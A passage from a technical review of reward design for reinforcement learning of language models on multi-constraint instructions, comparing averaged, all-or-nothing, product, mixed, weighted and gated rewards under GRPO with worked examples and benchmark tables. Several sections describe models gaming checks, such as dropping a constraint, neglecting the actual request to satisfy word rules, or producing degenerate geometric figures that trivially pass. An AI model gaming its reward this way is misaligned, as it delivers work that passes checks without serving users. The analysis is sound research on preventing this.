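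The parallel with reasoning is imperfect. Progress on a proof never falls, because a useful lemma stays available whatever the model writes next. Progress on a reply can fall, since a reply to the parcel customer can stay within the word limit for 80 words and exceed it with the next one.

Averaging can therefore cause the model to drop constraints only if something keeps it from reaching the policy that is best under both rewards. The constraints may compete, the model may be unable to meet them all together, or training may stop too early.

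Developers usually set GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model too low to matter. If the reference model meets constraints independently, the best policy under the averaged reward and the penalty multiplies the odds of meeting each constraint by e^(1/(nβ)), where n is the number of constraints and β is the weight of the penalty. Guo and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both use β = 0.001. With five constraints, the factor is e²⁰⁰, so the best policy would almost always meet even a constraint that the reference model meets one time in a million.

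Pyatkin and colleagues keep a dictionary of contradictory constraints so that no training prompt combines them, and *RECAST* takes its constraints from responses that already satisfy them. Constraints can still compete in a milder way. Even when a perfect response exists, trying to meet one constraint can make the model more likely to miss another. For example, a model that shortens a reply to 80 words may leave out the required refund date.

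**Limited ability.** Suppose two policies respond to the parcel instruction. Policy P always gets the bullets, date, tone and blame right but exceeds the word limit. Policy Q shortens its replies to fit the limit, and 60% of them meet all five constraints. The other 40% lose a bullet, the date and the formal tone, so they meet only two.

| Policy | Averaged reward | Full success | Constraints missed per reply |
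|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 | 60% | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

P gets a higher reward under averaging, although none of its replies is fully compliant, because it misses fewer constraints on average (last column). Maximising the average is the same as minimising the expected number of missed constraints, whereas an all-or-nothing reward depends only on how often a reply misses at least one.

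The result depends on how often Q fails and how many constraints it misses when it does. If each failed attempt missed two constraints instead of three, Q would earn 0.84 and beat P. With three misses per failure, Q still beats P if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. Averaging favours giving up a constraint only when trying to meet it puts several others at risk.

Another objection to the example is that it treats Q as a single unit, whereas GRPO scores each reply separately. Suppose a group of ten contains five replies from P and five typical replies from Q, of which three are complete and two failed. P's replies get an advantage of 0.10, Q's complete replies 1.05 and its failed ones −1.82, so training reinforces the complete replies far more than P's. If the model can learn what distinguishes them from the failed ones, Q will improve until it overtakes P.

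If the model can't learn the difference, perhaps because it can't keep count of its words, it can only make the whole approach more or less likely. Q's five advantages add up to about −0.48 and P's to 0.48, so training moves the model towards P. The example therefore depends on both a reward that averages and a model that has trouble predicting its own failures.

A model may also stop meeting a constraint partway through training, even if it would learn to meet that constraint with more training. Suppose an instruction has two constraints. At the start, 49% of responses meet only the first, 1% meet only the second, 1% meet both and 49% meet neither. In a simple model of learning, each of these four kinds of response has its own adjustable score, and training changes that score in proportion to the kind's frequency times its reward minus the mean reward, with the subtraction done first.

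The mean averaged reward is 0.26. Responses that meet only the first constraint get a push of 0.49 × 0.24, or 0.118, while complete responses get 0.01 × 0.74, or 0.007. Because the push toward half-right responses is sixteen times as strong, the model may mostly produce them for a long time before complete responses catch up. An all-or-nothing reward makes complete responses more likely and half-right ones less likely, but only 8% of groups of eight would contain a complete response, and the model would learn nothing from the other groups.

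The prediction changes if the model learns the two constraints as separate skills. The same percentages describe a model that meets the first constraint half the time and the second 2% of the time, independently. Averaging then gives the same credit for meeting the second constraint whether or not the response meets the first. The all-or-nothing reward gives credit only when the response meets both, so averaging works better in this case.

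### Reward ambiguity

Zhang and colleagues raise the related objection that averaging hides which constraints a response failed, a problem they call reward ambiguity. Responses B and C in the parcel example are ambiguous in this way because they broke different constraints but earned the same reward. A response may also earn a higher reward than another while doing worse on a particular constraint, and Zhang and colleagues argue that preferring it could teach the model to neglect that constraint.

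An all-or-nothing reward is even more ambiguous than an average. Five checks can produce 32 different lists of verdicts. Averaging sorts them into six reward levels, while the all-or-nothing reward assigns 31 of them the same score of zero. The only part of the objection specific to averaging is that a flawed response can receive a positive advantage, as B and C did.

The original group of four shows how this can go wrong. A, C and D kept to the word limit, and their advantages under averaging were 1.15, 0.23 and −1.61, which sum to −0.23. B overran the limit and had an advantage of 0.23. Averaging therefore slightly favours overrunning in this group, because D kept to the limit but did badly on nearly everything else. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the advantages of A, C and D sum to 0.58 and B's is −0.58, which favours keeping to the limit.

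One misleading group does little harm if others cancel it. Whether they do depends on how the constraints vary together. Averaged over many responses to an instruction, the link between meeting constraint i and earning a high reward is:

Cov(cᵢ, R) = [Var(cᵢ) + sum of Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) over the other constraints] / n

The variance is positive unless the model always or never meets the constraint. If constraints are independent, the covariances are zero and averaging favours every constraint in the long run. Ambiguity about which constraints raised the reward then only adds noise, which slows learning. Methods that tie each check to particular words in the response try to reduce this noise. The link between meeting a constraint and the averaged reward turns negative when meeting it coincides with failing others so often that the covariances outweigh the variance. Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't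 cause lasting neglect, which requires competition between constraints.

*ScopeIF* (2026), a training method that measures how badly a response violates each constraint, warns that finer scores may also let partial credit outweigh full compliance. A response that nearly meets all five constraints and scores 0.9 on each earns 0.9 without satisfying any of them, while one that fully satisfies four and scores 0 on the fifth earns only 0.8. *ScopeIF* limits the graded scores so that satisfying one more constraint always raises the reward. P can still outscore Q under this rule, because the rule ranks single responses and P's advantage is in its average.

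### Evidence of dropping in training

The warnings from Zhang and colleagues and from *ScopeIF* are inferences from the reward formulas, not from measured cases of a model giving up a constraint. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training with the averaged reward gave slightly higher scores than training with the all-or-nothing reward on most benchmarks, all of which count only full compliance.

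Zhang and colleagues tracked constraint-level accuracy for individual prompts during training, using Llama-3.2-3B and part of the MulDimIF benchmark. With the averaged reward, the model mastered a few prompts quickly, while accuracy on others kept fluctuating even late in training. Their replay method gave steadier progress. This fits the idea that averaging gives a noisy signal. But accuracy on a prompt can fluctuate without the model neglecting any particular constraint, so these results aren't evidence that the model drops constraints.

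*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) directly tests whether partial credit leads a model to drop constraints. On instructions with two constraints, it compares a reward of 0.5 for each constraint satisfied with a reward of 1 only when both are satisfied. When the model initially satisfied one constraint noticeably more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. Both rewards tended to work well when the model was about equally likely to satisfy each constraint at the start.

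In an appendix to the same paper, one constraint was again much easier at the start, but partial credit sometimes taught the model both constraints quickly, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. A difference in difficulty alone therefore doesn't predict whether a constraint will be dropped. The results fit the two versions of the calculation above, where the outcome depended on whether the model learned the constraints together or separately. They don't show how often dropping happens on lists of ten or twenty constraints, where each is worth much less of the reward but the model has many more it could sacrifice for others.

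Ordinary training curves can't show whether a model keeps dropping the same constraints. *Instructions are all you need* trains on lists of up to five constraints, along with mathematics and science questions. Its averaged reward rose from about 0.55 to 0.7 and levelled off by step 200. At that plateau, the model could be missing different constraints on different attempts or the same ones every time. To find out which, researchers would need the pass rate of each constraint over the course of training, under both rewards and on the same prompts.

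Guo and colleagues partly address this by logging hard and soft constraints separately. The reward for soft constraints rose from 0.411 to 0.445 in the first 100 steps, then fell back to 0.415 by step 200. Over the whole run, the share of instructions on which the model met all the hard constraints grew from 4.8% to 10.9%. They think the model learned the easy soft constraints first and then turned to the harder ones. The logs would look the same if the model had given up some soft constraints to meet hard ones.

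The log is hard to interpret. At the start, the model met all the soft constraints on 54% of instructions, so the average share it satisfied across all the instructions must have been at least 0.54, but the logged reward is only 0.411. The two figures may come from different prompts, or the logged reward may use a different scale from the published formula.

The best-documented loss is in how well models answer the underlying request, which the checks don't cover at all. When Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations with the averaged reward, the mean IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, but a judge's rating of how well the models answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar effect in their Tülu model, whose score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, dropped from 33.5 to 21.3. They give the example of a request for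 a tiramisu recipe that doesn't use any word twice. A model can satisfy that constraint most easily by neglecting the recipe.

These results confirm that models will fail one requirement to meet another when doing so earns a higher reward. They don't show that averaging is the cause, since an all-or-nothing reward built from the same checks would also give a good answer zero.

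## Products, mixed rewards, weights and gates

An all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for partial progress, and an averaged reward can be high even when the model misses the same constraint every time. Most alternatives either combine these two rewards or change how much each constraint counts.

### Products of graded scores

When every check returns 0 or 1, multiplying the results gives the all-or-nothing reward. Multiplication differs from that reward only when some checks return graded scores, such as a judge's estimate of 0.7 that a reply is formal. Suppose one reply to the parcel customer scores 0.9 on four constraints and 0.2 on the fifth, while another scores 0.7 on all five.

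| Way of combining | Uneven reply (four at 0.9, one at 0.2) | Even reply (five at 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Only the average ranks the uneven reply higher. In an average, a gain of 0.1 on one constraint makes up for a loss of 0.1 on any other. In a product, doubling one score makes up for halving another. Strong scores can therefore still outweigh a weak one, and the uneven reply would have the larger product if its weakest score were 0.26 instead of 0.2. With the minimum, raising the other four scores doesn't change the reward as long as the fifth is the lowest.

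The product and the geometric mean always rank responses to the same instruction in the same order, but GRPO also uses the distances between rewards. Suppose an instruction has twenty constraints and four responses. The first response scores 0.95 on every constraint, and the others score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 throughout. Their products are 0.36, 0.12, 0.01 and 0.001, which give advantages of 1.64, −0.01, −0.78 and −0.85. With the geometric mean, the advantages are 1.17, 0.65, −0.39 and −1.43. On long lists of constraints, the product acts much like an all-or-nothing reward, because the best response gets a large advantage and the weak ones get nearly equal advantages. The geometric mean acts more like an average, as long as no score is close to zero.

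A single zero score makes the product, the geometric mean and the minimum all zero. If a system uses one of these to combine hard constraints scored as 0 or 1 with soft constraints scored as probabilities, failing any hard constraint removes all credit for soft ones such as tone and relevance.

### A product and a sum compared in geometry

*Internalizing Geometric Law* (Cabral, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where a bad score on one constraint often hides progress on the others. The model reads a description of a geometric figure and writes a program that outputs the coordinates of every point and the radius of every circle. A solver then measures an error for each constraint, such as the distance between a point and the line it should lie on. The figure is correct if the squared errors add up to less than 0.001.

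Their baseline reward is exp(−(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) / 10), where rᵢ is the error on constraint i. This is the product of one score per constraint, exp(−rᵢ² / 10), so a single error of 5 multiplies the reward by about 0.08, however accurate the rest of the figure is. Their alternative adds the bounded scores exp(−rᵢ / 0.1), so badly violating one constraint loses only that constraint's score. A figure that satisfies fifteen of sixteen constraints exactly earns at least 15/16 of the maximum.

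The product gave a reward below 0.1 to 60% of the 3,893 partly correct figures, compared with 3% for the sum. The product also gave a reward above 0.9 to 21% of them, because it hardly penalises small errors. An error of 0.1 is enough to make a figure incorrect, but it multiplies the reward by only 0.999. In the sum, the same error cuts that constraint's score to 0.37. The two rewards differ in how strictly they penalise small errors as well as in how they combine constraints, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying instead of adding.

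Cabral and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on about 10,000 problems. In some runs they added a bonus for fully correct figures and a penalty for degenerate ones. The penalty discourages the model from placing all the points in the same spot, which trivially satisfies many geometric constraints. The table gives the percentage of problems solved completely. Hard problems have about sixteen constraints, and the last column covers 86 problems adapted from a school geometry benchmark.

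| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | School geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55 | 37 | 18 | 57 |
| Product | 47 | 41 | 10 | 55 |
| Sum | 46 | 41 | 9 | 62 |
| All-or-nothing | 63 | 51 | 35 | 59 |
| Product with bonus and penalty | 59 | 47 | 18 | 60 |
| Sum with bonus and penalty | 62 | 50 | 41 | 66 |

Replacing the product with a sum did not by itself help on hard problems, and both rewards left the model worse at them than before training. Cabral and colleagues point out that a figure meeting fourteen of sixteen constraints earns a high reward, so the model has little incentive to fix the last two. The sum outperformed the product only with the bonus and the penalty. Because the researchers added both at once, the runs don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding full success and how much from preventing degenerate figures.

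The hard set has only 100 problems and each reward had a single training run, so the best reward's lead of six problems over the all-or-nothing reward is weak evidence. Its lead of 23 over the corresponding product is harder to attribute to chance. The result may not carry over to constraints on text. Geometric errors have no upper limit, whereas a judge's score brings a product close to zero only if the judge is nearly certain that the response broke the constraint.

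### Mixed rewards

In the best run, a figure could earn up to 6 points from the sum and another 4 for being fully correct. Apart from the penalty, this is a mixed reward with α = 0.4:

R = α × (all-or-nothing reward) + (1 − α) × (averaged reward)

Adding the all-or-nothing part makes no difference in a group without a full success. That part is then 0 for every response, so if sᵢ is the averaged reward of response i, its mixed reward is (1 − α)sᵢ. The group's mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, which cancels:

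[(1 − α)sᵢ − (1 − α) × mean of s] / [(1 − α) × standard deviation of s] = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The advantages are therefore identical to those from plain averaging for any α below 1. This applies to most groups when constraint lists are long and full successes are rare. The advantages match only because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In variants that skip this step, the advantages in such groups are multiplied by 1 − α.

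Mixing does change the advantages when a group contains a full success. In the original group of replies to the parcel customer, A met every constraint, B and C each missed one, and D missed three. Their advantages depend on α as follows:

| α | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaged reward) | 1.15 | 0.23 | −1.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.09 | −1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| 1 (all-or-nothing reward) | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

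Once α exceeds 1/6, training no longer reinforces B and C, but it still discourages D more strongly than either. This happens only if the failed responses differ in how many constraints they miss, because otherwise averaging and the all-or-nothing reward give the same advantages.

A small α can also remove the incentive to drop a constraint. In the earlier example, policy P always exceeded the word limit and had an average reward of 0.80, while policy Q satisfied every constraint in 60% of its replies and averaged 0.76. With a mixed reward, Q scores higher than P when α exceeds 0.0625. This affects training only if the model sometimes produces replies that satisfy every constraint. Otherwise, the incentives are the same as under averaging.

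Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, recommend a version of this reward for graded scores. In their system, a language model builds training environments for agents that use software tools, and its prompt suggests this formula:

R = α × (product of the scores) + (1 − α) × (weighted sum of the scores)

Kang and colleagues intend the product to dominate, with the sum providing a learning signal when one of the scores is zero. Their prompt also specifies tasks that the untrained model completes about 30% to 60% of the time. At a 30% success rate, only 6% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so the sum would matter much less than it would with a long list of constraints. They compare whole training systems, so their results don't show whether this formula works better than a simpler one. *AdvancedIF* does test a mixed reward, which the section on direct comparisons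 covers.

### Weights and the trades they prevent

A mixed reward gives extra credit for full success but treats all constraints alike. A weighted reward, like Pyatkin and colleagues' sum, gives each constraint its own value:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight doesn't change which response scores higher. A model that gives up constraint i loses wᵢ of reward, so the weight prevents this trade only if wᵢ exceeds the combined weight of the other constraints the model could meet by giving up constraint i. When the gains are uncertain, the comparison uses expected values.

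For policies P and Q, let the word limit have weight w and the other four constraints a weight of 1 each. P never meets the limit but always meets the other four, so it scores 4 before dividing by the total weight. Q always meets the limit but fails three of the others in 40% of its replies, so its expected score is w + 4 − 1.2, or w + 2.8. Q scores higher than P if w is above 1.2, so a modest increase in weight is enough to remove the advantage of exceeding the limit.

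Weights also change the advantages within a group, and unequal weights distinguish between replies that each miss a different constraint. If the word limit counts double in the group of four replies, the advantage of B, the overlong reply, falls from 0.23 to −0.45, while that of C, the chatty one, rises from 0.23 to 0.45. Training then discourages B instead of reinforcing it, and reinforces C more strongly than before.

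A constraint's weight must exceed the combined weight of all the others to rule out every possible trade against it, and only one constraint can have a weight this large. A developer could instead rank five constraints with weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that no combination of lower-ranked constraints outweighs a higher one. With ten constraints, the top weight would be 512 and the bottom constraint would account for less than 0.1% of the reward. The model would learn almost nothing about the bottom constraint from groups whose responses also differ on higher-ranked ones.

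Weights can also arise by accident. If a checklist splits "formal tone" into separate checks for slang, contractions and a polite greeting, tone counts three times in a plain average. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) weights checklist items explicitly by importance. Importance is a sensible basis for weights, but it doesn't determine how large they need to be. In the example above, the threshold of 1.2 depends on how often Q fails and how many other constraints it then misses. A developer can measure these only by sampling responses from the model.

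### Adjusting the balance for each group

In *RLMR*, a 2026 paper on creative writing, Liao, Zhang and colleagues combine a model's score for writing quality with a check on whether the response satisfies all its constraints. They recalculate the balance between the two for every group of responses. They chose a strict check so that the model being trained would not trade one constraint against another.

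A fixed weighting can reinforce a well-written response that breaks a constraint. Suppose quality and compliance are each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, and only one of four responses complies. The compliant response has a quality of 0.4, so its reward is 0.7. The others have qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, so their rewards are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15. The mean reward is 0.39, so the response with quality 0.9 gets a positive advantage despite its violation.

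RLMR starts with the quality scores and subtracts the same penalty δ from every response that breaks a constraint. The penalty is large enough to put the best of these responses below the adjusted group mean by a margin γ:

δ = (n × m + n × γ − sum of the quality scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number that break a constraint, and m is the highest quality score among those k. Liao and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that score 8, 8 and 3. Only the second breaks a constraint. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2, or 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so the second response now has a negative advantage.

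The penalty guarantees only that violations get negative advantages. In this example, the compliant response with a score of 3 still ranks below the violating response, so training discourages it more. The formula also fails when every response in a group violates a constraint, because n − k is then zero. RLMR discards such groups, so on long lists of constraints it has the same shortage of usable groups as an all-or-nothing reward.

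Liao and colleagues trained four models on 8,739 writing prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench is a quality score, and WriteEval is the percentage of responses that a judge model preferred to a reference answer. ComplexBench, like IFEval, measures instruction following.

| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
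| Quality score only | 7.05 | 8.0 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Equal fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.4 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| RLMR without group filtering | 7.34 | 9.3 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

RLMR beat equal weights on every measure for this model, even without filtering out uninformative groups, so the penalty itself seems to help. Training only on the constraint check gave the best ComplexBench score but lowered writing quality. With the other three models, RLMR again beat equal weights on all four benchmarks, except that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 52.4 on ComplexBench with RLMR and 53.9 with equal weights.

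Liao and colleagues argue that fixed weights are impractical because the right balance depends on the scale of each score. However, they tested only an equal split, so a fixed weighting with more emphasis on compliance might have worked as well.

### Counting only the constraints that apply

RLMR makes credit for writing quality depend on compliance. A gated reward can also make credit for one constraint depend on whether that constraint applies or whether the response meets another constraint. Suppose the parcel instruction also included "if the parcel was insured, state the refund date; otherwise, offer a voucher". At most one of these requirements applies to each customer.

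If a customer's parcel was uninsured, the correct reply offers a voucher and no refund date. A reward that averages over both requirements is higher for a reply that offers the voucher and also states a refund date. If no reply in the group states a refund date, the inactive requirement does no harm, because it lowers every reward by the same proportion, which again cancels. Averaging over inactive constraints is therefore a problem because it teaches the model to cover both branches. An all-or-nothing reward over both requirements would be worse, since every correct reply would get 0.

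The UTU Team (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, avoid this by counting only active constraints. Their method, RAIF, first checks whether the response puts its reasoning and answer in the required format, and scores the answer only if it does. The answer earns 2 points if it satisfies every active constraint, the fraction satisfied if it meets only some, and −2 if it meets none. (The printed formula could also mean the number satisfied, but then four constraints out of five would earn more than all five.)

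Except for responses that satisfy no constraints, this is a mixed reward with α = 0.5. A full success earns 1 point for the fraction satisfied and 1 more as a bonus. The −2 for satisfying nothing has a large effect on GRPO. Suppose a group contains no full success and its four responses satisfy 80%, 60%, 40% and none of the active constraints. If the last response earned 0, the advantages would be 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. With −2, they are 0.75, 0.57, 0.40 and −1.72. Training therefore reinforces the 40% response, even though it fails most of its constraints, and the gaps between the top three responses shrink.

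After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ComplexBench score rose from 71.0 to 76.2 on chains of steps and from 65.7 to 69.2 on instructions that require choosing a branch. It barely changed on simple lists (85.9 to 86.6) or on instructions that combine branches and chains (62.7 to 63.0). These gains can't be credited to the gate, because the UTU Team also trained the model to reason before answering and used new training data. Their main ablation varies the data, a filter for useful reasoning and the imitation of expert responses, but not the reward.

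### Rewards that follow the logic of the instruction

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, from the same group as the curriculum study, extend the idea to steps that depend on one another. They arrange the constraints of each instruction in a tree and apply a different rule to each kind of branch:

- For parallel constraints, which must all hold, the reward is the average.
- For a sequence of steps, the reward is also an average, but each earlier step that the response did not fully satisfy multiplies the score of a later step by λ, normally 0.5.
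- For a condition, only the branch that applies counts. GPT-4.1 decides which branch this is from the user's input.

In a sequence of three steps, failing only the last earns 0.67, failing only the second earns 0.5, and failing only the first earns 0.33. Early steps therefore carry more weight, and a model can't gain by skipping the first step to make sure it completes the last. Replies that each fail a different step also earn different rewards. The penalty makes less sense if the later steps don't depend on the earlier ones.

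One of Ren and colleagues' examples shows both the penalty and a side effect of the tree. The model must output "READY", then write bullet points, then translate a summary into Chinese. It must also meet two requirements for articles about finance and a constraint on commas. The response omits "READY" but completes the other two steps, so the sequence earns (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.33. The response meets both finance requirements, for a score of 1, but breaks the comma constraint, for a score of 0. The total reward is (0.33 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.44.

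A plain average over the six active constraints would be 0.67. Half of the difference comes from the penalty for missing "READY", and the other half comes from averaging within branches first, which gives the comma constraint a third of the total weight and each step in the sequence only a ninth. A developer who uses such a tree is also choosing weights, and an isolated formatting constraint can end up counting three times as much as a step in the main task.

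Ren and colleagues tested each part of the design by removing it and retraining DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Enigmata Arithmetic is a set of logic puzzles with numbers.

| Training | IFEval | CFBench | Enigmata Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 | 3.7 |
| Full method | 71.5 | 47.0 | 14.3 |
| Structured instructions, no penalty for failed earlier steps | 68.7 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| Structured instructions, inactive branches counted | 67.9 | 44.0 | 11.3 |
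| Structured instructions, plain average | 67.6 | 42.0 | 10.7 |
| Plain lists of five constraints, plain average | 69.1 | 45.0 | 7.7 |

When training on structured instructions, the full reward beat a plain average by 3.9 points on IFEval and 5 on CFBench. But the plain average did better on both benchmarks when training on ordinary lists instead, and the full method beat that combination by only 2.4 and 2 points, respectively. Structured training data therefore seems to help with ordinary instruction following only if the reward takes the structure into account.

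Ren and colleagues also varied λ with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 73.9 on IFEval before training. After training, it scored 78.4 with λ = 0.3, 79.7 with 0.5, 77.4 with 0.7, and 75.0 with 1, which removes the penalty. The penalty accounts for most of this model's gain on IFEval, but less than a third of the other model's. They give no error bars, and the gap between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7 is about a dozen IFEval prompts, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

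These benchmarks are also a poor test of what the reward is designed for. IFEval consists of simple lists, in which every constraint applies and none depends on another. The most relevant results come from the nested instructions in ComplexBench, which combine branches and sequences. On the most deeply nested of these, the full method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0 to 45.9 and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 54.7 to 69.1. Both gains are measured against the untrained model, so they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of training on structured instructions. Ren and colleagues also compared their reward only with averages. An all-or-nothing reward restricted to the active constraints would be a natural alternative, particularly for sequences where one failed step makes the rest useless.

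## Group normalisation and credit for single constraints

GRPO rescales these rewards within each group before using them to update the model. This can remove distinctions that the developer built into the reward.

Averaging also prevents zero-variance groups less often than the earlier calculation for twenty independent constraints suggests. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, sampled 16 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for each of 988 prompts with one to five constraints. The averaged reward varied within 47.7% of the groups, and the all-or-nothing reward within 17.7%. In 17.4% of groups, every response satisfied every constraint, so the model had nothing left to learn on those prompts. In about 35%, all 16 responses failed exactly the same constraints, so no way of combining the verdicts could produce a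 signal. Only 0.2% of groups had responses that failed different constraints but all earned the same averaged reward.

Success rates again differ more between prompts than was assumed in the calculation. The problem was smaller on MulDimIF, where the constraint lists are longer. The averaged reward varied within 74.8% of groups there, and in about 9% of groups the responses all failed identically.

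### What rescaling discards

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues name three failures of group normalisation. All three can occur under the averaged reward, even in groups of four responses to an instruction with five constraints.

**Low-variance amplification.** When a group has only two reward levels, the advantages depend on how many responses are at each level, not on the distance between the levels. If three responses satisfy four of five constraints and one satisfies all five, the best response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the three weaker responses satisfied no constraints, although the gap would be five times as large. A single mistake by a judge model in a group of otherwise equal responses therefore causes a full-sized update.

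In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues therefore overstate the danger in saying that advantages can grow without limit when the variance is small.

**Zero-variance collapse.** If all four responses satisfy four constraints, every advantage is zero.

Subtracting the group mean hides how many constraints a response satisfies in absolute terms. Suppose a prompt has five constraints. If three responses satisfy none and a fourth satisfies one, the advantages are −0.58 for each of the three and 1.73 for the fourth. Training then reinforces a response that breaks four constraints as strongly as it would reinforce a perfect response in a group where the other three each satisfied four.

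It is debatable whether this last property is a fault. Satisfying one constraint is better than satisfying none, and partial credit is meant to reinforce small improvements. Subtracting the mean also preserves the ranking of responses to the same instruction. But it lets a group of responses that fail almost every constraint influence the model as much as a group that satisfies nearly all of them.

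### A fixed anchor and heavier penalties

MDP-GRPO, the method that Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues propose, adds a second advantage that doesn't depend on the group. For an instruction with n constraints and a response with averaged reward r, it is:

δ = 2√n × (r − 0.5)

The quantity δ compares the response with an imaginary model that meets each constraint with probability one half. That model's scores would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so δ is how many standard deviations the response scores above or below that mean. With five constraints, a perfect response gets 2.24, one that misses a single constraint gets 1.34, and one that misses all five gets −2.24.

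The method then passes both δ and the usual advantage z through a function that limits large values and gives more weight to negative ones:

f(v) = 1.25 × tanh(0.8v) if v is positive, and 2 × tanh(0.8v) if v is negative

The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The final advantage is 0.8 × f(z) + 0.2 × f(δ). For the four groups above, the results are:

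| Constraints satisfied by the four responses | GRPO advantages | With anchor and shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 5 | −0.58 for the 4s, 1.73 for the 5 | −0.49 and 1.12 |
| 0, 0, 0, 5 | −0.58 for the 0s, 1.73 for the 5 | −1.07 and 1.12 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58 for the 0s, 1.73 for the 1 | −1.07 and 0.57 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.20 |

The anchor separates the first three groups, and the response that satisfies only one constraint now gets about half as much reinforcement as a perfect one. But if the four replies in the last row all exceed the word limit, training now reinforces all four.

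If the model earned 0.8 on this instruction whatever it wrote, these pushes would cancel out over many updates, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one and can't all rise. The anchor gives a useful direction only if the model sometimes scores higher or lower in other groups. The model can't learn from it how to meet a constraint that none of its responses meet.

Two of the variants that Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues tried fit this reading. In one, they replaced the 0.5 with the group's own mean wherever that mean was higher, so good but uniform groups again produced no anchor signal. The training reward then matched or slightly exceeded GRPO's. In the other, they doubled the anchor's share of the advantage from 0.2 to 0.4, which moved the model further from its starting point without a corresponding gain in reward.

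The shaping weakens the signal from successes when they are rare. In a group of eight with one success, shaping alone cuts the success's advantage from 2.65 to 1.21 and moves each failure's from −0.38 to −0.59. The seven failures together then outweigh the success by more than three to one. The success seems to deserve more weight than the failures on long lists of constraints, where it may be the only example of full compliance in many groups.

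The third component changes the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. GRPO normally uses one temperature for the whole group. MDP-GRPO mixes several, for example 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, so that a group contains both predictable and unusual responses, which are less likely to all receive the same reward.

### Results on two small models

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with each component and with several combinations. The table gives instruction-level accuracy averaged over both models and three tests: IFEval, FollowBench and their own set of 500 prompts.

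| Training | 8 responses per group | 4 responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| GRPO | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| Mixed temperatures | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| Anchor | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Shaping | 49.2 | 47.3 |
| Anchor and shaping | 50.4 | 46.7 |
| Full method | 49.7 | 47.6 |

With eight responses, the full method beats GRPO on every test for both models, but leaving out the mixed temperatures improves all six results. With four responses, mixing temperatures helps, and on its own it does as well on average as the full method. This makes sense because four samples at one temperature are more likely than eight to all earn the same reward. A developer with a fixed group size would probably need only part of the method.

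The gains are also uneven. For Gemma, the full method adds 1.7 to 4.2 points to GRPO at a group size of eight. For Llama, it adds 1.3 points on IFEval and less than half a point on the other two tests. The abstract reports that strict satisfaction improves by up to 5.0% for Llama, but the full method gains at most 2.0 points over GRPO on this measure, and no variant gains more than 4.0. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

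The improvement is clearest on longer lists of constraints. On prompts with five constraints, the combination of anchor and shaping satisfied all five about 20% of the time, compared with about 12% for GRPO (both figures are read from a chart). If five-constraint prompts make up a fifth of the test set, the difference is about eight prompts.

### Normalising each constraint separately

MDP-GRPO still starts from one number per response. GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the rewards apart until after normalisation:

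1. For each constraint, subtract the group's mean verdict and divide by the standard deviation of the verdicts.
2. Add the results for each response, with weights if some constraints matter more.
3. Normalise these sums again over the whole batch of instructions, to keep their scale stable.

The first two steps give the following values for the original four replies to the parcel customer. All four replies have three bullets, so the bullet constraint contributes nothing.

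| Response | Length | Date | Tone | Blame | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 | 2.73 |
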